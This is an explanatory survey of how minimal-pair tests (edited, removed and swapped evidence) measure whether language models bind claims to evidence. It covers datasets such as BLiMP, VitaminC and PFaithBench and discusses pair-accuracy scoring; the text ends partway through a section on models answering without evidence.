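# What minimal-pair tests show about whether models bind claims to evidence

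## How can two nearly identical inputs show whether a model binds a claim to its evidence?

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one controlled detail that changes the correct answer. The method comes from phonology, the study of speech sounds. English "pat" and "bat" differ only in their first consonant and mean different things, so English speakers must treat /p/ and /b/ as separate sounds. Mid-twentieth-century phonologists relied on such pairs to work out the sound systems of unfamiliar languages.

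The same reasoning applies to language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Suppose a model reads a document and correctly judges that it supports a claim. The model may have used the sentence that supports the claim. It could also have learned the fact in training, or relied on the claim sharing most of its words with the document, or on a phrase in the claim that usually goes with true claims. One correct answer is consistent with all four explanations. If the verdict stays the same after someone changes the detail in the document on which the claim depends, that detail did not produce the verdict.

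### Sentence pairs

Researchers used minimal pairs to test language models on grammar before using them to test how models handle evidence. Early studies each covered one or two constructions. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covered twelve areas of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the test needs no question or extra training. The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. GPT-2, then a leading model, scored 81.5%, individual human judges scored 88.6%, and a model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 61.2%.

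Some of these pairs already test whether a model links the right words. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the verb has to agree with "sisters" even though "Cheryl" is closer to it. GPT-2's accuracy was 22 points lower when a sentence had a distracting noun like this. So a model can have learned that verbs agree with nouns and still link a verb to the wrong noun.

Why compare two sentences at all, instead of asking whether one sentence is probable enough? A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because it is an odd thing to say. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as a sum over possible messages m and over g, which is 1 when the speaker expresses the message grammatically and 0 otherwise:

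P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The last factor, P(m), can outweigh the others. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely talk about several moons. If both sentences in a pair have nearly the same message, P(m) roughly cancels and the comparison depends on grammar.

Leivada and colleagues had objected that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison lacks something people have. Hu and colleagues answer that if their formula is right, probability should separate unpaired sentences poorly, and their data fit this prediction. When they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, no probability-based score exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The same models chose correctly in roughly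 80% of matched pairs. This seems a good answer about measurement, but it leaves open the separate question of whether models judge sentences the way people do.

BLiMP is now of little use for testing strong models. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, note that its format has spread to more than a hundred languages. They asked three current models to pick the more natural sentence in each of the 348 BLiMP pairs with individual human judgments, and the models chose the same sentence as the human majority in about 94 to 95% of them. In 19 of those pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP labels acceptable, so a perfect score would not mean much either.

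A model can also pass a minimal-pair test by relying on simple word patterns. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports results for 14 models on a multilingual set of pairs involving words like "ever" that normally need a negation nearby. The best predictor of success on a pair was whether simple counts of word sequences already solved it. A minimal pair controls only for what its two members share, and this limit matters more when the test involves evidence.

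### One approval record, three kinds of pair

The example starts with the evidence "Ana approved the refund and Ben approved the invoice" and the claim "Ana approved the refund". The claim stays fixed while the evidence changes. The last column counts how many of the claim's three content words ("Ana", "approved", "refund") still occur somewhere in the evidence.

| Version | Evidence | Right verdict | Claim words present |
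|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana approved the refund and Ben approved the invoice. | supported | 3 of 3 |
| Edited | Ana approved the voucher and Ben approved the invoice. | not supported | 2 of 3 |
| Removed | Ben approved the invoice. | not supported | 1 of 3 |
| Swapped | Ana approved the invoice and Ben approved the refund. | not supported | 3 of 3 |

In an edited-evidence pair, the original and edited versions contain the same claim, but one fact in the evidence differs, so the verdict should differ too. VitaminC, a well-known fact-checking test, uses such pairs.

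The original and the version without Ana's clause form a removed-evidence pair, in which only the original contains the supporting passage. Many tests of this kind require a third response, which is declining to answer. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) keeps a question fixed and varies the evidence in four ways. The model should answer and cite the supporting passage whether it appears alone or among irrelevant passages. It should abstain when the support is removed, and report a conflict when a contradicting passage is added next to the support. This last condition differs from an edit because the old fact remains in the text.

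A swap pair consists of an original and a version in which the same elements exchange roles. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) uses similar pairs of sentences, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", to test whether models can tell if the two mean the same thing. Models trained on earlier paraphrase datasets scored under 40%. Those datasets had hardly any pairs that shared the same words but differed in meaning, so models could learn from them without using word order. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85%. Winoground applies a similar test to images and captions.

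A test can also keep the evidence fixed and change the claim. "Ana approved the invoice" is then a hard negative for the original record, which is a wrong claim, caption or option that differs from the right one in a single detail.

### Why matching features cannot solve a swap

Binding means representing which attribute, role or source belongs to which item, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists have studied it for decades. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) adopts an account from that field, in which the binding problem arises whenever one shared set of representational resources must represent several distinct things at once.

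A model can score claims without binding by using bag-of-features matching, which counts the words or features a claim shares with the evidence and ignores how they combine. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) illustrates this by representing a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. Because order doesn't affect a sum, "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" and "The smart elephant saw the gray girl" have the same vector.

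The general argument takes a few lines. Let c₁ be the caption "red cube and blue sphere" and c₂ the caption "blue cube and red sphere", and let e₁ and e₂ be the images that they describe. Write F(x) for the set of features in x. A feature matcher is any score of the form

s(c, e) = h(F(c), F(e))

for some function h, however complicated. Both captions contain the features red, blue, cube and sphere, and so do both images. Hence F(c₁) = F(c₂) and F(e₁) = F(e₂), and all four combinations get one and the same score:

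| | Image e₁ | Image e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Caption c₁ | h(F, F), should match | h(F, F), should not match |
| Caption c₂ | h(F, F), should not match | h(F, F), should match |

Whatever the threshold for "match", the scorer labels either all four cells a match or none of them, so it gets two right. Better features of the same kind do not help, and neither does a more sophisticated h.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the missing information using two codes. The feature code lists which features a scene contains, and the object code lists which combinations of features it contains. For both images above, the feature code over (red, blue, cube, sphere) is (1, 1, 1, 1). The object code over (red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere) is (1, 0, 0, 1) for the first image and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the second. The object code determines the feature code, but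 not the other way around. If a test shows these two images equally often, the feature code carries no information about which one is on the screen, while the object code carries the one bit needed to tell them apart.

Real models can come close to this idealised scorer. CLIP, a widely used model, turns images and captions into vectors and compares them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports a test in which CLIP chose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three synthetic datasets, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

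Language models process words in order, so their design doesn't force them to be feature matchers. Yet Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that in four models, the overall similarity between two sentence representations followed syntax and did not reflect whether the same person performed the action. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did track who did what. Information about roles was therefore present, but it affected overall similarity less than it affects human similarity judgments.

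A feature matcher can pass an edited-evidence pair much more easily. Suppose it calls a claim supported only if every content word of the claim appears in the evidence. Changing "refund" to "voucher" in the evidence reduces the matches from three out of three to two, so the verdict correctly flips. It flips because a word is missing, even though the matcher never linked Ana to anything.

This depends on which word the editor picks. If the editor changes Ana's verb instead, the evidence becomes "Ana rejected the refund and Ben approved the invoice". The claim is now false, but the same scorer returns "supported" because all three claim words are still present; "approved" is still in Ben's clause. When the old value also appears elsewhere in the evidence, an edit works rather like a swap, at least against a scorer that only looks for the claim's words. Two edited-evidence tests of the same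 size can therefore differ a good deal in how much binding they require.

### What four imagined models would do

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training, as opposed to what the prompt supplies; papers call it parametric knowledge. To give it a role in the example, imagine that the firm's real records were in the training data and that Ana did in fact approve the refund. Four idealised models then produce these results on the claim "Ana approved the refund":

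| Imagined model | Edited-evidence pair | Removed-evidence pair | Swap pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the claim | same verdict twice, 1 of 2 right | same verdict twice, 1 of 2 right | same verdict twice, 1 of 2 right |
| Answers from stored knowledge | "supported" twice, 1 of 2 right | "supported" twice, 1 of 2 right | "supported" twice, 1 of 2 right |
| Matches features | verdict changes, 2 of 2 right | verdict changes, 2 of 2 right | "supported" twice, 1 of 2 right |
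| Binds, and judges by the result | verdict changes, 2 of 2 right | verdict changes, 2 of 2 right | verdict changes, 2 of 2 right |

The claim-only model and the stored-knowledge model both ignore the evidence, so their output cannot change when only the evidence changes. Pairs can therefore detect both kinds of model but cannot distinguish between them. Invented names would, because a model has no stored knowledge of an invented person's approvals but can still use a give-away phrase in the claim.

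Models can often judge a claim correctly without seeing the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on only the claims in FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset. It scored 61.7%, while always giving the most common label would score 33.3%. The people who wrote FEVER's false claims often used phrases like "did not" and "failed to", and the classifier learned to recognize them. A score obtained without the evidence or image is called a blind baseline, and it measures how well a model can predict the answer from the claim or question alone.

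One test built on the FEVER dataset takes each claim and its evidence, adds a second claim and second piece of evidence about a contrary fact, and pairs each claim with both pieces of evidence. Each claim is true according to one piece of evidence and false according to the other, so a classifier that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. Three classifiers that read the evidence scored 81 to 86% on the ordinary FEVER items, but all three fell below 60% on the newly written pairs.

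Crossing two claims with two pieces of evidence rules out models that read only the claim, and also models that score the claim and the evidence separately and add the results. Such an additive score has the form s(c, e) = a(c) + b(e). To get all four combinations right, the model must score both true combinations above some threshold and both false ones below it, so the true pair must have the larger total. But both totals equal a(c₁) + a(c₂) + b(e₁) + b(e₂), so no additive score can pass, and the claim and the evidence must interact in any score that does.

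Matching words is an interaction between claim and evidence, though, and the design of Schuster and colleagues is weaker than a swap at ruling it out. One of their claims calls Tim Roth an English actor, its partner calls him an American actor, and the two pieces of evidence differ in the same word. A model that only matches features can pair "English" with "English" and classify all four claim-evidence pairs correctly. The two-by-two design tests binding only when the two claims contain the same features as each other and the two pieces of evidence do too.

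Editing the evidence and removing it give the same result for each of the four pure types of imagined model, but the results can differ for models that mix types. A model that follows the evidence whenever it mentions Ana, and otherwise falls back on memory, passes the edited pair and the swap pair but fails when Ana's clause is removed. A model that only checks whether the evidence mentions Ana passes when the clause is removed but fails the edited and swap pairs. Real models are probably all mixtures, which is a reason to run more than one type of pair on the same material.

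### Two ways to count

Item accuracy is the share of individual inputs that a model answers correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers both members correctly. A model that ignores the evidence gives the same answer to both members of a pair. Because the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one right in every pair, so its item accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions inside larger systems, illustrates this with a model that answers yes to both members.

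A model that guesses by coin flip also has 50% item accuracy, but it gets both members of a pair right a quarter of the time. In general, the chance level for a group is the product of one over the number of options for each member. A model that ignores the evidence and answers at random, saying yes with probability q, gets both members right with probability q(1 − q), which never exceeds 25%. Pair accuracy well under 25% on two-option items therefore suggests that the model sticks to one answer, since a model guessing by coin flip would score near 25%.

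*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) relates the two scores by classifying each pair as both right, both wrong or split, with the three shares adding up to one. Its pairs share a single correct answer, so they are not minimal pairs in the sense used here, but the counting is the same. If A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies on the first and second members, pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both right) lies between A₀ + A₁ − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the smaller of A₀ and A₁. The choice of score therefore matters much more for middling models than for very good ones. If both accuracies are 50%, pair accuracy can be anything from 0 to 50%, but if both are 95%, it must be between 90 and 95%.

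Deswal's quartets, which present each of 40 questions in four versions, show the gap between answering correctly and judging the evidence correctly. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, answered 73.8% of the answerable items correctly under both a plain prompt and one that told it to classify the state of the evidence first. But it got all four versions right for 50% of the questions under the plain prompt and only 15% under the classification prompt, mostly because it now reported a conflict where support was missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, answered 91.2% of the answerable items correctly and got 85 to 87.5% of the full quartets right. One question moves the quartet score by 2.5 points, which is far too little to explain Qwen's 35-point drop.

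Pair accuracy is a strict measure that can miss a model's sensitivity to the difference between two inputs. To get both members of a yes-or-no pair right, a model must put the probability of yes above one half for the member whose correct answer is yes and below one half for the other. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 fails, even though it responds to the difference. *DecisionPivot* therefore also reports pair direction, the share of pairs in which the member whose correct answer is yes gets the higher probability of yes. BLiMP also uses a relative measure, comparing two sentences, so its chance level is 50% even though it counts pairs.

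### Depending on the evidence and attaching it to the wrong item

An answer or action is grounded if it depends on the evidence supplied, so that it changes when that evidence changes. The feature matcher is grounded in this sense, because its verdict changes when "refund" is removed, but it lacks binding. A model can also have binding without grounding, if it correctly represents that the record pairs Ana with the invoice but then answers from stored knowledge.

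Researchers often cannot tell from the output alone which of these went wrong, so they also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to find out what information is present. To test whether the model uses that information, they can use activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

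*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) applied probes and interventions to eight language models in dialogues where a user asks for something, such as a restaurant booking, and later changes a detail. Both the old and new values remained readable at the places where the user had mentioned them. Blocking the model's access to the place where a relevant value first appeared reduced accuracy on values from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking unrelated stretches of the same length had almost no effect, so the models were plainly using the dialogue.

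The models were much less reliable at identifying which value currently applied. In matched dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue, pair accuracy ranged from 2.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Guessing between the two values would give 25%, far above the Qwen model's score.

Poor binding was still only part of the problem. Dokme and Heck sorted 687 cases in which the same Qwen model had left a required detail out of its database query. In 230, the model showed no sign of having detected that the detail was needed. In 38, it favoured a wrong value over the current one. In 197, it favoured no wrong value but still omitted the detail, and the other 222 fitted no category. The categories depend on thresholds applied to measured signals, so the exact split should be treated with some caution, but the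 results are a reason not to treat every failure on a pair as a failure to bind.

The distinction matters in practice for agents, which are language models that call tools over several steps and act on the results. For example, an agent might be told to pay a refund if Ana has approved it. The approval record says that Ana approved the refund and Ben approved the invoice. The agent finds "Ana", "approved" and "refund" in the record, and pays. Its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards the action, may cite the record at every step, but the trace is faithful only if it reflects what produced the payment. Deleting Ana's clause stops the payment, so the agent passes a removed-evidence pair. But the agent still pays when the two objects are swapped, so that Ben approved the refund and Ana approved the invoice.

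## Does a model change its verdict when the evidence is edited?

Researchers began editing evidence because fact-checking models scored well without reading it. The claim-only classifier that Schuster and colleagues trained on FEVER scored within 8 points of the best evidence-reading system of the time. In the training data, claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted" 83% of the time. To check whether factual knowledge also helped, they trained two versions of a second claim-only model, one with word vectors learned from a large body of text and one with random vectors. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%. Knowledge in the word vectors therefore added about three points, and most of the lead over guessing probably came from how people had worded the claims.

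*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) gives similar figures for RoBERTa, a stronger model, which scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. Excluding claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%, a gain of only 13 points from reading the evidence. A high score on FEVER therefore does little to show whether a model used the evidence.

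### Contrast sets and rewritten training data

One response was to write better test items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to items from ten existing datasets, usually changing the right answer. A contrast set is a group of these near-identical items. The main score, consistency, extends pair accuracy to groups by counting a set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. People who knew the datasets well wrote the edits without checking them against a model, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses.

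On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% on the original items to 71.1% on the edited ones, and its consistency was 59%. The edited items were not much harder for people, whose scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where researchers who had not written the edits took the test themselves. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but not that it is right everywhere nearby, because nobody can write out all the neighbouring items.

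*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used edits for training as well as testing. One of its tasks was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Crowd workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis just enough to change the correct label. When they rewrote the premise, the evidence changed while the claim stayed the same. After training on the original data, BERT, an early language model, scored more than 30 points lower on items with rewritten premises than on the original items. A model given only the hypotheses classified 69% of the original items correctly, but it did little better than guessing after training on the original and rewritten data together.

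Models can also learn shortcuts from rewritten data, because the people who write the edits have habits. A film-review classifier trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewritten reviews. When trained only on rewritten reviews, it scored 62.5% on originals and 89.1% on rewritten reviews. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewritten reviews.

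### VitaminC

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, took most of their edits from revisions people had made to update Wikipedia. They collected around 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out about 305,000 changed sentences that seemed to alter a fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of these. Many of the others changed only the wording, for example by replacing "stringent" with "drastic".

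For each factual revision, annotators then wrote two claims where possible. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the opposite. When annotators could not write a direct contradiction, they used the label "not enough information". If a revision only added or deleted a fact, they wrote a single claim. This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs.

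Real revisions disproportionately involve facts that change often, like case counts. To cover other kinds of fact, annotators rewrote evidence from FEVER to make a false claim true or a true claim false, and wrote a contrary claim to go with it. These synthetic revisions added 163,180 pairs, for a total of just under 489,000.

One of the real revisions updates the sales figures for Toyota's Prius hybrids. The old sentence puts Prius sales at 4.7 million, or 66.8% of a company total of 7.053 million. The new one puts them at 5.264 million, or 65.4% of 8.048 million.

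| Claim, in short | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 million sold, over 65.5% of the total | supported | refuted |
| Over 5 million sold, under 65.5% of the total | refuted | supported |

Neither "5 million" nor "65.5%" appears in either sentence, so counting shared words doesn't help. A model has to work out that 4.7 is less than 5 and that 66.8 is more than 65.5. The annotators had instructions to avoid copying exact phrases and values, because otherwise true claims would share more words with their evidence than false ones.

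The example tests grounding and arithmetic well, but it is a weak test of binding. In principle, a model could attach the wrong sales figure to the Prius, since the sentence also gives the company total. But a model could get all four combinations right just by accepting the first claim if it finds any figure below 5 million and the second if it doesn't. A model that compared only the percentages could also get them all right, because both halves of each claim change from true to false together.

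The results for two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, show how much a high FEVER score can hide:

| Model and training data | Verdict changes with the evidence | Accuracy on real revisions | Accuracy on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FEVER only | 56% | 55% | 95% |
| Smaller, FEVER and VitaminC | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| Larger, FEVER only | 65% | 59% | 96% |
| Larger, FEVER and VitaminC | 91% | 89% | 96% |

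The first column shows how often the verdict on a FEVER claim changed when the model saw contrasting evidence. Getting both items in a pair right requires a change of verdict, so the smaller model's pair accuracy was at most 56%, even though it answered 95% of ordinary FEVER items correctly. Training on VitaminC corrected most of the failures to change verdict and lowered FEVER accuracy by less than one point.

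Training on word swaps did not prepare a model for these edits. Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with swapped words, and it scored 93 out of 100 on PAWS. They then used it to tell factual Wikipedia revisions from mere rewording. On a scale where 50 is chance, it scored 72, while a baseline that measured only the size of the edit scored 71. A classifier trained on VitaminC scored 92. They guess that scrambling names produces changes unlike those real editors make. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat edits and swaps as measures of the same skill.

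### When following the evidence counts as a mistake

On VitaminC, a model scores well by changing its verdict to match edited evidence, even when that evidence is false. If someone edits a passage to say that no president ever honoured Tom Hanks, the model should reject the claim that one did. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, count the same behaviour as a failure. They are concerned with fact-checkers that search for evidence and sometimes find bad evidence. Such a system should keep a verdict that was correct before it saw the evidence.

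They first asked seven language models to judge each claim ten times without evidence. If all ten verdicts agreed, they counted the model as confident about that claim. They then showed each model false evidence on claims it had judged correctly, and true evidence on claims it had judged wrongly. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence in two ways. Entity edits replaced names, places and dates with others of the same type, while semantic edits rewrote the passage to contradict the original more broadly.

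When shown false evidence, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B kept 30%. DeepSeek did far better by the standard of Sun and colleagues, but Llama did better by VitaminC's, which rewards a model for changing its verdict when the evidence changes. Both standards are valid, because a model should follow the document when asked whether it supports the claim, but should sometimes go against it when asked whether the claim is true. Unless a test makes clear which question the model should answer, the score will partly measure how the model interpreted the task.

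Llama doesn't simply follow whatever it reads, however, because true evidence corrected only 31% of its confident errors. The figure for DeepSeek was 41%. False evidence was more than twice as likely to mislead Llama as true evidence was to correct it. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the false passages to contradict something, while the true ones came from existing collections and are sometimes vague. For example, the original evidence on the claim that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts describes the law as nearly five years old and a blueprint for federal legislation, which hardly refutes the claim.

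Most of the models kept their original verdict more often under entity edits than under semantic ones, with Llama 3 8B the exception. For Mistral-7B, persistence was 56% lower under semantic edits. But some of the entity edits change too much to show whether models are good at spotting a wrong name. In one, a Russian offensive from Russia into Ukraine becomes an offensive from Germany into Poland, with a new year and new regions. The edited passage is about a different event, so it doesn't contradict the original claim. The sensible response would be to abstain, as when the evidence is missing, but the test allows only "support" and "refute". A model may keep its first verdict because the new passage is irrelevant to the claim.

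Three annotators checked 100 of the false passages and found that 90% of the entity edits and 86% of the semantic edits gave the misleading signal that the test needed. The failed edits, roughly one in eight, are too few to explain Mistral's drop but enough to blur comparisons between models with similar scores. All seven models are well behind the best of late 2026. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version balanced persistence and correction much better than the smaller ones, so the rates for stronger models may be quite different.

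### Keeping the source and editing the claim

Systems that write long reports with citations need the reverse test, which keeps the source fixed and checks whether a verifier notices that an edited claim no longer matches the source. It doesn't measure whether the source influenced the writer. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built such a test from a single report on 25 topics, including Amtrak and black holes. They altered roughly 60% of the claims using 19 types of edit, which produced 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewer checked them all. Eight models then judged the pairs.

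In one altered claim, a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum, so the judge should reject the claim. A feature matcher would also reject it, because the word "finite" isn't in the definition. The 19 types of edit differ widely in whether a feature matcher would catch them. The table below sorts them by how the edit is worded, and the last column gives the average rejection rates Leung and colleagues report for particular types.

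| Types of edit | Could a feature matcher catch it? | Rejected by the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, number, entity or location; magnitude error; exaggeration; minimisation; near miss; fabricated detail | Usually, because the new word or figure is missing from the source | Minimisation about 86% |
| Irrelevant claim; fact from another topic; source on the wrong topic | Yes, because few words match | No separate figure |
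| Negation | Only if it counts words like "not" | Near 100% |
| Partial truth; semantic drift; overgeneralisation; outdated information | Sometimes | Partial truth about 86%, semantic drift near 100% |
| Reversed causation; wrong attribution | Not if the source contains all the same words and names | Wrong attribution about 86% |

Reversed causation is the clearest case for binding because "the drought caused the famine" and "the famine caused the drought" form a swap pair. Detecting a wrong attribution also requires binding when the source mentions both people. For example, the source may attribute a discovery to Ana and a prize to Ben, while the claim attributes the discovery to Ben. If Ben's name is not in the source, a matcher can catch the error.

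Judges do about as well on some types of edit as on others, and the small differences do not depend on whether an edit needs binding or only matching. Wrong attribution, which needs binding, is among the three hardest types, but minimisation is just as hard and often only changes a number. Reversed causation has no figure of its own, but it falls within the reported range of about 86% to 100%.

These rejection rates are also less impressive than they look, because the cited source supported the claim in only 18.4% of the 624 claim-source pairs. A judge that rejected everything would be right 82% of the time and would catch every edit. The judges did lean toward rejection, wrongly rejecting between 18% and 47% of supported claims, depending on the model. A strict word matcher would make the same mistake, since a fair paraphrase uses words that the source does not. Each claim also appears in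 only one version, either altered or intact. Testing whether a judge responds to the edit would require showing it both versions and counting the pairs in which it accepts the intact one and rejects the altered one. The judge that rejected 47% of supported claims could hardly pass more than about half of such pairs, however many edits it caught.

Older results on contrast sets point more clearly to models doing worse when a question requires binding. Gardner and colleagues edited some items from DROP, a reading test with questions about numbers and the order of events. They added a reasoning step to some and changed the order of events in others, for example by exchanging the dates of two battles, which makes a swap pair. A leading model of the time scored 67.5 out of 100 on the items with added steps and 47.3 on the reordered ones. This is suggestive at best, because the two groups of questions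 also differ in other ways and the model predates the large language models of 2020.

### The same evidence for two different questions

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, repeat the evidence word for word and change only the causal question. Suppose that some schools adopt a new programme and others do not. Comparing them makes sense only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. The evidence is that their sixth-grade mathematics scores followed similar trends before the programme. This favours a comparison of sixth-grade results but has no bearing on a comparison of ninth-grade results, for which the right label is "wrong target". The other two labels are "challenges" and "unresolved". A model that relies only on how favourable the evidence sounds will give both questions the same label and fail the pair.

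The 49 pairs cover nine ways of checking a causal study. Two human reviewers, working independently, gave the same label to 95 of the 98 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, labeled both prompts correctly in 4 pairs when Kong and Li took its highest-scoring answer. Random guessing among four labels would do so in about 3.

They also trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations, using 144 separate prompts with known labels. It got 21 pairs right. Comparing this with the model's own answers is a little unfair, because the probe was trained for this task and the model was not. But a classifier with the same training got only 8 pairs right when it saw just the model's scores for the four answers. So the activations carried information about the right label that was mostly missing from the answer scores. A probe on prompts without the evidence got no pairs right, so the result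 did not depend on clues in the question alone.

Even so, 21 of 49 pairs is a modest result. The probe was right on 30 of the questions that the evidence addressed and 37 of those that it did not, so it had to get at least 18 pairs right. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right on 29 and 38, which also makes 18 the minimum, and it got exactly 18. In each of the other 31 pairs, it got one question right and one wrong. A probe that gave both questions the same label would often produce this pattern, so the Llama probe may frequently have failed to tell them apart.

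A model may also be able to solve some of these pairs by matching words. "Sixth-grade" appears in the evidence and in only one of the two questions, so a model could look for that overlap without understanding what the evidence tests. Kong and Li compare the probe with three text classifiers, which got at most 4 pairs right, but none of them directly counts the words that the question and the evidence share. Overlap is probably less useful for pairs that change the assumption under test or the kind of effect a study estimates.

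*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap between a model's activations and its answers to yes-or-no questions about which of two things causes the other. The gap was largest when the evidence in the prompt went against common sense. A readout of the activations still matched the answer the evidence supported, while the model's "yes" or "no" was weak or misleading. The direction in the activations that carried this information was stable, but it could not be used to switch the final answer.

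## Does a model stop answering when the evidence is removed?

An edited passage, like the Wikipedia revisions in VitaminC, still contains an answer, so a model can pass by following the edited text. In a removed-evidence pair, one version of the passage no longer contains the answer. A model that relied on the passage should then decline to answer, while a model that has memorized the fact can answer as before.

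Accuracy with the full passage cannot separate these two models, because the passage and the model's memory usually agree. Suppose a model takes the answer from the passage on a share r of the questions and recalls the right answer on a share m of the rest. Its accuracy is

r + (1 − r) · m

A score of 90% is consistent with both r = 0.9, m = 0 and r = 0, m = 0.9. Routes other than reading can contribute a large part of a score. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that accuracy on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, fell by only 43% when models no longer saw the passages. None of the remaining accuracy comes from reading the passages, though some of it must come from guessing among the printed options rather than from memory.

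A removal test also cannot show that a model ignored the passage when it was present. The model may have used it then and relied on memory only after the passage was removed. If the model still answers, that shows only that it could answer without the passage.

### Answering too much and abstaining too much

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a test of 3,344 pairs. In each pair, a model gets the same question twice, once with a passage c⁺ that contains the answer and once with a passage c⁻ that does not. In one pair, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one stops after "compulsory education".

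For 1,000 questions that need several passages, Zhang and colleagues replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model deleted the answer or made it vague, and two postgraduate students discarded the rewrites that failed, between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Under the prompt, the tested model must answer only from the passages and otherwise write "I don't know".

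A second language model sorts each response as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). With y⁺ for the response to c⁺ and y⁻ for the response to c⁻, the measures are:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Over-answering | P(y⁻ is C or W) |
| Over-abstention | P(y⁺ is IDK) |
| Leakage | P(y⁻ is C) |
| Decision accuracy | P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ is IDK) |
| Strict accuracy | P(y⁺ is C, and y⁻ is IDK) |

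Leakage is meant to detect stored knowledge, since the model gives the reference answer without having seen it. The last two measures are pair accuracies, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero on both.

The test covered 27 open-weight models. Twelve of them have a built-in reasoning mode that Zhang and colleagues switched on and off, which makes 39 configurations. On average over the four parts of the test, over-answering was the more common error in 34 of these (Zhang and colleagues count 35). Five of the configurations, in percent:

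| Configuration | Correct with evidence | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81.4 | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 78.5 | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78.4 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 79.5 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on had the highest accuracy of all 39 models when the evidence was present. But it did about as badly on pairs as Olmo-3-7B, because it tended to keep answering when the evidence was removed. Olmo-3-7B made the opposite error and tended to decline even when the evidence was present.

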